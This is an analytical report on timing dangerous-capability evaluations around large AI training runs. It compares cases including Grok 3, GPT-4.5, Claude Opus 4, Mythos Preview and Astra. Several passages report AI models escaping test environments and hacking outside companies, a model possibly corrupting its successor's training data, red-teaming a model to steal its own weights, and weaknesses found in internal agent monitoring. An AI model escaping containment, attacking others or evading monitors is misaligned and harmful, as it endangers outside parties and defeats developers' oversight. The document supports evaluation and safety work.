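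This kind of damage could outlast the model that caused it. If a model corrupted its successor's training data in the three months between the end of its training and its scheduled test, finding the problem in the first model would not repair the second.

Developers do run some checks before internal deployment. Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February 2026. Most of the results in the model's system card, the safety report published that April, came from the final version.

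According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours appeared only in monitored internal use after the review. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so a pre-release test would have come after most of them.

Speeding up the review doesn't solve the problem on its own. If *d* were cut from 21 days to one, results would arrive at 4.3 times the old model's effective compute even at *r* = 30, well within a sixfold buffer. But evaluators can't learn in one day how a model behaves on tasks that run for days across a company's network.

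Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss, but it has gaps too. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Outside oversight of developers' internal use of AI models is recent and still limited. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal deployment appeared absent. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice now cover it, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internally deployed models. They propose reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. After a sudden jump in compute, the rule on updates would matter more, because a developer could train and start using a much stronger model within 90 days.

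### Theft of model weights

Training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the risk from a model's use by withdrawing it from the public or stopping staff from using it internally. But once a dangerous model exists, someone may steal its weights even if the company halts training, as METR points out, and a pre-release test does little to prevent this.

For known weapons, theft is a weaker reason to worry about late tests, if Anthropic's reasoning about jailbreaks is right. Theft matters more for novel weapons and automated research, where a single capable group with a stolen model could do great harm. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

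An earlier test result protects the weights only if the developer can act on it. Staff can restrict access or delete a checkpoint quickly, but stronger security may take months to build. If a developer starts a run without that security, getting the result on day 50 instead of day 57 may make little difference to the risk of theft.

Security therefore has to come before training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive announcing in November 2026 that the company would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment.

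### The training and testing environment

A model can also do harm while a developer is training or testing it. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

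These incidents are the clearest evidence for the fourth premise, since the harm reached outsiders without any public release. They are mainly relevant to the thresholds for hacking and misaligned models, because a model in a datacenter can attack another company's computers directly but would need people or laboratory equipment to produce a pathogen.

None of these accounts lists a compute step as a cause. But more chips would let a developer run more agents at once, and testing more often would put dangerous models in the test environment more often. Elicitation adds to the risk because it requires model versions that rarely refuse. A developer that tests for hacking more often also needs an environment that can contain the model.

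## Five model generations compared with the test schedules

Five episodes from 2025 and 2026 can be used to check whether the premises held at the same time: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's Astra. The record is uneven because developers often describe their tests in detail but rarely disclose how much compute they used.

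### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 3 is the clearest public example of a new datacenter leading to a much larger training run. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI trained Grok 2 on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and intended its new Memphis cluster for Grok 3. That cluster had 100,000 chips, nearly seven times as many. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put Grok 3's pretraining at ten times Grok 2's compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch in February 2025, xAI's researchers gave a range of 10 to 15 times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). If each chip worked at the same rate as before, the run must also have lasted 1.5 to 2.2 times as long.

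xAI has not published the number of operations or the dates of the run. Suppose pretraining took 120 days, roughly the time between the cluster's opening in September 2024 and Musk's announcement in early January that pretraining was complete. At ten times the compute, the run passed twice Grok 2's total on day 24, four times on day 48, six times on day 72 and eight times on day 96. OpenAI's 2023 rule would have called for three tests during such a run. Anthropic's fourfold rule and Google DeepMind's sixfold rule would each have called for one.

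xAI had no rule of this kind. It had published a draft safety framework a week before the launch, but the draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The final version appeared in August 2025, after xAI had released both Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Musk predicted in July 2024 that Grok 3 would be the most powerful AI in the world when it came out. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3's reasoning version scored 85% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 80% for the best rival, OpenAI's o3-mini. So a tenfold increase in compute put xAI only slightly ahead of its rivals. A jump that mostly catches up with rivals is less worrying for a test schedule, because other companies have already tested models of similar ability. A company already in the lead would not have those tests to guide it.

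With Grok 4, in July 2025, xAI put the increase in compute into reinforcement learning. It ran this stage "at pretraining scale" on its cluster, by then 200,000 chips, and reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient. Trends that staff noticed while training Grok 3's reasoning version had suggested that the method could be scaled up much further, but xAI published no comparable forecast for dangerous abilities.

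Accounts differ on the size of the increase. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* puts the whole training process at more than ten times the previous model's. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo reports a tenfold increase for reinforcement learning alone, which fits xAI's description better.

Suppose Grok 4's pretraining used as much compute as Grok 3's, and its reinforcement learning used the same amount again. Since reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold between the two models, Grok 3's reinforcement learning would have used a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. Total compute would then have risen from 1.1 to 2 times Grok 3's pretraining compute, an increase of about 80%. A rule that requires a test when raw operations double or quadruple would not have required one. A rule based on effective compute might have, because it would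 also count the efficiency gain.

Outsiders had little information about Grok 4 when it came out. xAI published its model card, which summarizes the model's tests and safeguards, only in August, about six weeks after the release. A July comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no uplift trials from xAI. These trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It is therefore unclear whether either Grok model passed a level that another developer would have treated as dangerous, or whether xAI's staff knew at the time.

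### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month that xAI released Grok 3. Like xAI, OpenAI did not disclose its model's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 20 times GPT-4's. OpenAI said at the launch that it had pretrained the model across several datacenters, so the extra compute came partly from linking sites rather than from a single new cluster.

In its system card, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as Medium risk overall. The company's 2023 framework allowed it to release models rated Medium, but not High. On most of the framework's tests, GPT-4.5 scored below OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini. A forecast based on the number of operations used in training would have ranked GPT-4.5 above both.

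OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and again on the finished model, so this case also comes closest to the schedule the company had promised. Reaching 20 times GPT-4's compute involves four doublings, and the 2023 rule required a test after each. The system card does not list the checkpoints by compute, so it is impossible to confirm that staff tested after every doubling.

GPT-4.5 is good evidence that a large increase in training compute can leave dangerous abilities below a threshold. It is weaker evidence that the increase was harmless, because OpenAI had not given the model the training in long reasoning that made o1 strong. Adding such training later could make the same model much more capable, and tests of the original version would not show by how much.

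### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in February 2025 and found it far enough below the threshold for helping novices make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it had improved on related tasks, and staff expected a model near or over the threshold soon. After the release, the company decided to prepare stronger safeguards for its next leading model, Claude Opus 4, even if tests had not yet shown that it needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that staff wanted the protections ready before the policy required them and expected to need several attempts to get them right.

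About three months later, Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". The company also ran a human uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute. In Anthropic's system card, the Opus 4 group's plans scored about 2.5 times as high as those of the internet-only group.

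Anthropic released the model on 22 May with the stronger safeguards, before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It continued the evaluation and said it might remove the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. The company also said that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. This affects the test schedule, because results take longer when a delay would matter most.

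Besides classifiers, the safeguards included more than 100 security controls and payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks. One of the controls limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Since the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to catch.

Anthropic called the decision precautionary, but its policy required stronger protections when staff could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Only the early preparation was voluntary, and without it the company would probably have had to delay the release or argue that weaker evidence was enough.

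Despite early preparation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release, so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Before that, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change affected one kind of attacker, but a developer facing a deadline has an obvious incentive to make such changes.

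Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questions whether the tests supported Anthropic's decision. The company had to decide whether it could rule out that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon. Weak tests make that harder, so they favor applying the safeguards. They would count against Anthropic's conclusion if the aim had been to prove that the model had this ability.

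How much compute contributed is unknown, because Anthropic has not disclosed the training compute of Opus 4 or linked the model to a new datacenter. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, improved less and did not approach the threshold. If the two models shared most of their methods, size probably explains part of the gap, but Anthropic has not said how their training differed.

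### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most earlier releases and measures it with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Staff fitted two straight lines to the scores of the company's best models over time. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where they placed the break between the two.

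The range is wide because the method uses few models, and few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure this model precisely. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. In a later fit, the company placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the previous trend of 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, was close to that trend again. On the evidence available that spring, this looks more like a one-time jump for a new class of model than a lasting change of pace.

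Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people who had done the work. It offered this mainly as evidence that AI had not sped up its own development, and said it could not give the public details. Compute may also have contributed, since a research advance can make a larger training run worthwhile. Anthropic did not disclose how much compute it used to train the model or where the training took place.

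The cyber gains were more obvious than the general trend. Anthropic gave models 50 sets of crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build working attacks, in a setup without some of the browser's defenses. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, but Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, the score rose less sharply, from 67% to 83%.

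Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found a major advance in building attacks. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated network attack with 32 steps, though it needed up to ten attempts. The article judges some other results to be consistent with a model either on trend or several months ahead. These findings are compatible, because a small gain on each step could explain the sudden success, as with the 50-step task.

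Anthropic ran automated weapons tests on multiple checkpoints of the model. Expert probing and uplift trials take longer, so staff ran those on an earlier version and used the automated scores to check that it was comparable to the final one. Before Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review, staff could begin using a version once training tests suggested it was ready.

About a dozen small projects ran in parallel during the review. In one, researchers replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, and in another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long tasks. Such tasks are hard to simulate, the worst behavior is rare, and the short deadline led people to look for blatant failures. Also, only a small group had access to the model, so they used it in fewer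 situations than would arise in ordinary use.

Wide internal use began on 24 February, and the system card followed six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic's policy required an analysis because the model was significantly more capable than any in its previous Risk Report. The July 2026 version of the policy allows 30 days after the company finds a much greater internal risk. The same timetable would comply with that version only if Anthropic had reached that finding on 8 March or later.

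Anthropic limited the model to partners that maintain important software, largely because of its cyber skills. The policy's thresholds gave little guidance about those skills, and according to the system card, the policy did not require the limit. The tests under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Even if it had timed those tests perfectly, Anthropic could have missed the most urgent danger if staff had not also tested for hacking.

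Mythos Preview exceeded top human performance on all the automated tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out the ability to automate research, so those tasks could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, however often Anthropic ran them. The company relied instead on experience inside the firm. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

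Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites Mythos Preview as evidence that binding rules are needed. It proposes that outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of danger, and that the government be able to block deployment. The tests would have covered the missing category, cyberattacks.

### Astra

On 2 August 2026, OpenAI announced Astra along with ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version, according to 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), a Chinese news report. Five days later, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Under its framework, a model is at this level if it can do either of two things:

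- find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal.

The results announced on 2 August show that staff were using some version of the model for research before the company recognized the danger. It is unknown how long Astra had been at that level.

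OpenAI had given earlier notice of a different threshold in June 2025, when it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached High capability in biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI released its first model rated High in February 2026, and a model that might be Critical followed within about six months. That gap is no longer than the longest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports.

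Some of the company's forecasts had been too low. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model. Astra was not involved, but the error concerned the same kind of ability.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the Hugging Face incident. The pause was not a response to the Astra results. It covered recent models intended for release, including some of Astra's training, while staff strengthened the isolation and monitoring of research systems. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was released late partly because "everything was paused" and partly because the company then took extra time over safety.

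In response to the determination on 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI moved safety work to more secure systems first, and many training and testing jobs had yet to move by 18 August. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

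OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company used smaller runs to check the model's behavior and safeguards, and restarted the large run on 28 August. This run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI found the possible Critical ability before this larger increase in compute. If the run had gone ahead first, the company would have been scaling up a model whose existing abilities it did not yet understand.

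On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included some of the answers, staff built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the program that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test while writing far less text, and it used two previously unreported flaws. In separate work with experts, it took control of a computer through a well-defended browser.

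Confirmation took 25 days, slightly more than the 21 days the earlier worked example allowed for a full test. At the speed in that example (*r* = 10), effective compute would rise by another 2.8 times the old model's level during those 25 days. OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule the ability out, without waiting for confirmation, and Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.

Whether OpenAI followed its own stop rule for Critical models depends on how one reads the rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 7 August the company had not determined that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, it considered the safeguards sufficient, so the strict halt never clearly applied. A company could avoid a halt by delaying its determination in this way, although OpenAI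 announced its suspicion early and held back its largest run.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Astra or where it trained the model. The company's pretraining loss had begun to fall faster in February 2026, while its Abilene campus was growing, so new datacenter capacity may have contributed to the capability. Public accounts of Astra do not include this explanation, and the capability could also have come from reinforcement learning or better methods.

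### Compute, method and the timing of tests

The table sets out the six models. Its compute figures compare each model with a predecessor and come from company statements or outside estimates.

| Model | Rise in compute | Timing of dangerous-capability tests | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 10–15× Grok 2, on a new cluster | None published before release | Public release |
| Grok 4 | 10× Grok 3's reinforcement learning | None published before release | Public release; model card six weeks later |
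| GPT-4.5 | About 20× GPT-4 (estimate) | Throughout training and before release | Rated below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | Undisclosed | Before release; threshold unsettled | Stronger safeguards at release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Undisclosed | During training, before internal use and during it | Release limited to partners |
| Astra | Undisclosed | During development, after research use had begun | Training slowed; release delayed and limited |

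No row shows both a large increase in compute and a serious finding about danger. Companies or outside researchers have given figures for the compute behind Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, but no published pre-release test placed any of them over a threshold. Tests of the other three models led developers to add safeguards or change their plans, but nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into them. The five cases therefore do not document a new datacenter pushing a model over a threshold. They do not rule it out either, because the compute figures that would settle the question are missing.

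There is better evidence for changes in method as a cause. OpenAI's smaller reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on most of its own danger tests, and Anthropic traced at least part of the jump at Mythos Preview to particular research advances. But method and compute are hard to separate, as xAI needed both a more efficient way to run reinforcement learning and a cluster large enough to use it. When a developer has an improved method ready, a new datacenter may produce a much larger jump than the chips would on their own, and GPT-4.5 is a poor guide to the effect of that combination.

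Developers acted before public release in all three cases with a serious finding. For Opus 4, they had begun preparing safeguards months earlier. For Mythos Preview and Astra, staff were already using the models when important evidence arrived. The number of tests that came before or after a crossing cannot be determined exactly. Anthropic did not establish before release whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it had no formal cyber threshold for Mythos Preview. OpenAI has not dated Astra's crossing. Astra is the only one of the six models whose developer confirmed a crossing, and the confirmation came after the crossing.

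In the published accounts, no fixed compute or calendar interval prompted the decisive tests. Anthropic tested Opus 4 while preparing a release and tested Mythos Preview in response to signs during training, while OpenAI found Astra's cyber skills when evaluating the upcoming model. This favors reviews at each new stage of development over reviews on a calendar, but the sample is heavily selected. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are well known for their size, and the later Anthropic and OpenAI models for what tests found. Five such cases cannot show how often a jump in compute leads to a threshold crossing, and they would not include a crossing that nobody detected.

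## Tests before and during a large training run

A developer that knows when a datacenter will open can begin testing before the larger run starts. It can train small models to forecast what the large one will do, and it can test its current model with the amount of computing power that the new site will make available. During the run, it can test checkpoints at set multiples of compute. All of these tests can falsely reassure staff, usually because the model they test is weaker than the final one.

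### Forecasts from smaller models

To forecast a large model's test scores, the developer trains several small models with the same design, mix of data and post-training. Staff test each small model, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to full size. Three models with 1/300, 1/100 and 1/30 of the full run's compute would together add less than 5% to its cost. Developers already pay some of that cost, because they train small models to fit scaling laws.

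The choice of test probably matters more than the number of models. Suppose the old model makes a mistake on 10% of steps in the 50-step task, and the new run will end with 10 times the old model's effective compute. If the error rate halves with every fourfold rise in compute, the finished model will make mistakes on 3.2% of steps and complete the task 20% of the time. If the error rate halves with every doubling of compute, those figures become 1% and 60%.

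Staff could tell the two cases apart by training a model with a quarter of the old model's compute. It would make mistakes on 20% of steps in the slower case and 40% in the faster one, but its score for the whole task would be close to zero in both. Some developers have begun to give partial credit or break hard tasks into component skills, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practices among its member AI companies.

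Research on ordinary benchmarks gives mixed support for such forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* cites strong results from a "ladder" of small models, but those results come from benchmarks where the model only has to rank a list of possible answers. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites an earlier finding that compute predicted the combined score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on individual tasks. A weapons threshold is more like an individual task, so forecasts for it will probably be less accurate than forecasts of a general index.

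A change in the training recipe can also make the forecast inaccurate. A trend line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the models that set new records after October 2024 were all reasoning models. The developer can reduce this error by applying its newest post-training methods to the small models, but a method that does little for a small model may do much more for a large one.

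The size of the increase is another problem. Snell and colleagues' method fine-tunes small models to predict when an ability will emerge. It worked for compute increases of up to fourfold, but the run in this example is a tenfold increase. Once the run has used 2.5 times the old model's compute, its final total is only four times what it has used so far. Staff can then replace their original forecast with one that starts from a recent checkpoint.

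Companies should still write down their original forecast. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that, before a training run, companies tell the public or trusted partners its expected dates, compute and capability level, and how they will monitor it. If a checkpoint then exceeds the forecast capability level, the company will find that result harder to dismiss.

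### The current model at a larger inference budget

Before the new chips are running, the developer can also measure how much its existing model gains from longer reasoning. A test covers a limited number of tasks, so staff can give each task 10 or 100 times the usual compute on the chips they already have. The new site mainly increases how many tasks can get that much compute at once.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured such gains at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt. When a model's working memory filled up, the setup replaced earlier text with a summary so the model could continue. Models could also submit new answers after a first try.

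The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
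| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models differed widely within the two large averages, and the FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems. Gains on the software tests were small because the usual budget was already large, but on HealthBench even a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

Cybersecurity is the more worrying case. The institute tested ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this test didn't show the most they could do. Newer models also did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A developer that tests every generation with the same small budget may therefore underestimate its models' abilities by more each time.

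The scoring was generous because a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and pass if any of them was correct, though a real user might not know which one to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when it didn't. The results with feedback are a fair guide to hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. They're a poorer guide to biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

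McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against inference compute instead of a single score. If the curve flattens before reaching the amount of compute that the new datacenter will allow, the developer has some reason to expect little improvement from longer reasoning alone. If it is still rising, the last score is only a lower bound. Five attempts at each of the 71 hacking challenges would use at most about 18 billion tokens, a modest amount for a company about to fill a datacenter. This test would still not measure what thousands of copies could do together, and it would give no information about the next model.

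### Why an unfinished model scores too low

During the run, staff can test a checkpoint each time effective compute reaches a set multiple of the old model's level, so tests happen more often on a faster cluster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers set test frequency by both elapsed time and growth in effective compute, a schedule that would also cover improvements made after training.

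But a checkpoint taken straight from the run is weaker than a finished model with the same compute. One reason is the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Developers usually keep it high for most of a run and lower it near the end. Lowering it lets the weights settle instead of overshooting good values, and test scores can rise quickly.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, documents this effect. The developers branched off copies of an 8-billion-parameter model during training and lowered the learning rate only on the copies. Scores on every branch improved rapidly soon after. Scores on the main run also rose sharply when the developers lowered its learning rate late in training, especially on reasoning and grade-school mathematics. Someone who had tested only the checkpoint just before that point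 would have missed the rise.

*EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts partway through a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently did worse, both on general tests and in mathematics.

Testers may not be able to add a fixed correction. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that lowering the learning rate improves loss by a constant 2.45%, but in diffusion models, which produce text differently from the usual kind of language model. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that the improvement varies with the training settings and is larger for larger models. Its models had well under a billion parameters, but the trend suggests that a correction measured on small models may not carry over to a frontier run.

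The safer method is a short finishing run. Staff copy the checkpoint, lower the learning rate on the copy, give it the post-training used for the last released model, and test the result. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets the phase of lowering the learning rate at about 20% of the steps trained so far. In the earlier worked example (*r* = 10), finishing runs at 2, 4 and 8 times the old model's compute would occupy the whole cluster for 3.6, 7.2 and 14.4 days. Together they would add about 25 days to a 90-day run, which few developers would accept.

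*WSM* (2025) approximates the finishing run with much less compute by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints, which smooths out some of the overshooting. At various points in a long run, averages of four checkpoints closely matched models that had gone through the full phase of lowering the learning rate. The developer could use an averaged checkpoint for routine tests and keep the full finishing run for results that are hard to interpret.

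Post-training complicates both methods. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that models whose learning rate stayed high scored worse than models whose rate was lowered before fine-tuning, but better afterwards. So the branch that looks strongest before post-training may not be the strongest after it. Fine-tuning both versions and using the higher score would address this with little extra compute.

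Even a finished model can score too low if testers don't bring out its abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agent tasks, changing how testers brought out a model's abilities made a much larger difference than changing the model version. Refusals are a familiar part of the problem, and they lowered scores on several weapons tests when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, but that version also refused occasionally.

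Testers can reuse the last model's best prompts, tools and fine-tuning on each new checkpoint. This makes the scores comparable, but the tests can still miss capabilities that only a technique nobody has invented yet would reveal. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported finding oversights that had put the company at risk of underestimating the model, and those tests were far more thorough than anything a developer could repeat at every checkpoint.

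### A quick screen and a slow test

Thorough tests take too long to repeat at every multiple of compute, so the developer can test in two stages. Staff first run an automated screen at each multiple. If a score passes the alert threshold, experts begin slower tests of the same ability.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can typically finish automated comparisons with earlier models within days. For a model near a threshold, testing the particular skills a novice would need to make a weapon typically takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results raise concern. Full attack simulations, in which volunteers work with and without the model, are so demanding that the Forum suggests running some of these studies periodically instead of for every model.

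*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to connect the stages. Trials with people can take months, so researchers would use the trials they already have to fit an equation such as

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the extra help that a model gives people with a harmful task, each B is the model's score on an ordinary benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. For a new model, staff would run the cheap benchmarks and calculate U. They would hold a new human trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted U passed a preset level. The difficulty is that few such trials exist, so the weights would be uncertain, and most uncertain for a model unlike any in the data.

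The alert threshold should be low enough to produce some false alarms. A false alarm takes up a few weeks of the experts' time, but failing to detect a real danger can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI roughly followed this approach with Astra, acting on a few days of evaluations and confirming the result 25 days later.

Expert tests are also imperfect. Anthropic reports that when chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two rated it on par with a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a zero. With so few people, the result may depend heavily on who takes part and how well they use the model.

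A screen can also miss an ability that nobody has written a test for. General benchmarks offer some protection, since a model that scores far above the trend on all of them deserves a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers tracking such "leading indicators" throughout training, but notes that live dashboards for them were not yet established practice in 2025 and that testing during training still needed research.

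Since then, developers have reported more of this testing. Anthropic tests multiple checkpoints throughout training and bases its final judgement on the trend as well as the version it plans to release. Google compares checkpoints after each post-training run and may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Waiting until post-training to test avoids most of the problems with raw checkpoints, but it leaves a long pretraining run largely untested.

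### A plan for a 90-day run

Suppose the new cluster trains 10 times as fast as the last one and the run lasts 90 days. Before the run starts, the developer trains the small-model series, records a forecast and tests the current model at the larger inference budget. It then screens checkpoints at 2, 4 and 8 times the old model's effective compute, on days 18, 36 and 72. Each screen takes three days, one to average the checkpoints and fine-tune the result and two to run automated tests.

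The table compares these screens with 21-day tests that begin on the same days, if training continues in the meantime.

| Mark | Day | Screen result | Effective compute by then | 21-day test result | Effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 18 | day 21 | 2.3× | day 39 | 4.3× |
| 4× | 36 | day 39 | 4.3× | day 57 | 6.3× |
| 8× | 72 | day 75 | 8.3× | day 93 | 10× (run finished) |

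On day 39, a developer using only slow tests would learn what the model could do at twice the old compute, while one using the screen would already have results for four times. If the capability threshold lies at six times, as in the earlier example, the run reaches it on day 54. The slow test at twice the old compute could still give a warning in time, but only if the danger was already visible at that point. If the danger became visible between two and four times, the developer using only slow tests would find out on day 57, three days after the run reached the threshold.

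The 21-day tests would also require a second team, because the first two marks are only 18 days apart and the second test would have to begin before the first had finished. On a cluster 30 times as fast, the run would reach 9 times the old model's compute by day 27, when the result of the first 21-day test arrived. The result of the three-day screen would arrive on day 9, when the run had reached 3 times the old model's compute.

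The slow tests are still useful after an alarm. If the old model was just under the alert threshold, the screen at 2× should trigger the alarm on day 21. Expert results would follow on day 42, 12 days before the crossing. If the screen triggered the alarm only at 4×, the expert results would come on day 60, six days after the crossing, and the developer would have to decide whether to slow or stop training from the screen results alone.

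The full finishing run is worth its compute when the result at 4× is unclear. It takes the whole cluster for 7.2 days, so the main run pauses while staff wait. If each light fine-tuning uses 1% of the main run's compute, the small models and three screens add about 8% to the total, not counting the tests themselves. One finishing run adds another 8%.

The developer can also start its pre-release tests early. Experts could begin testing the 8× checkpoint on day 72, and automated tests could later check whether the final version differs much from it. Anthropic did something similar with an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The final version will have 25% more pretraining and its full post-training, and if it differs a lot from the checkpoint, the experts would have to repeat at least some of their work.

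Reinforcement learning needs its own compute marks for testing. In the rough calculation for Grok 4, a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning raised total compute by only about 80%, which would not reach even the 2× mark. Staff could count reinforcement learning compute separately and run a screen each time it doubles. They might have little time, because according to *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary, OpenAI could do most of the training for the next version of Astra within a week. If so, a three-day screen could report partway through training, but a 21-day test would finish two weeks after training ended.

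### Saturated tests and models that recognize a test

A test becomes *saturated* when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them, as happened with many of the tests that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. If the screening test in a two-stage plan is saturated, every checkpoint scores above the alert threshold and goes to the experts, so the developer is back to relying on slow tests.

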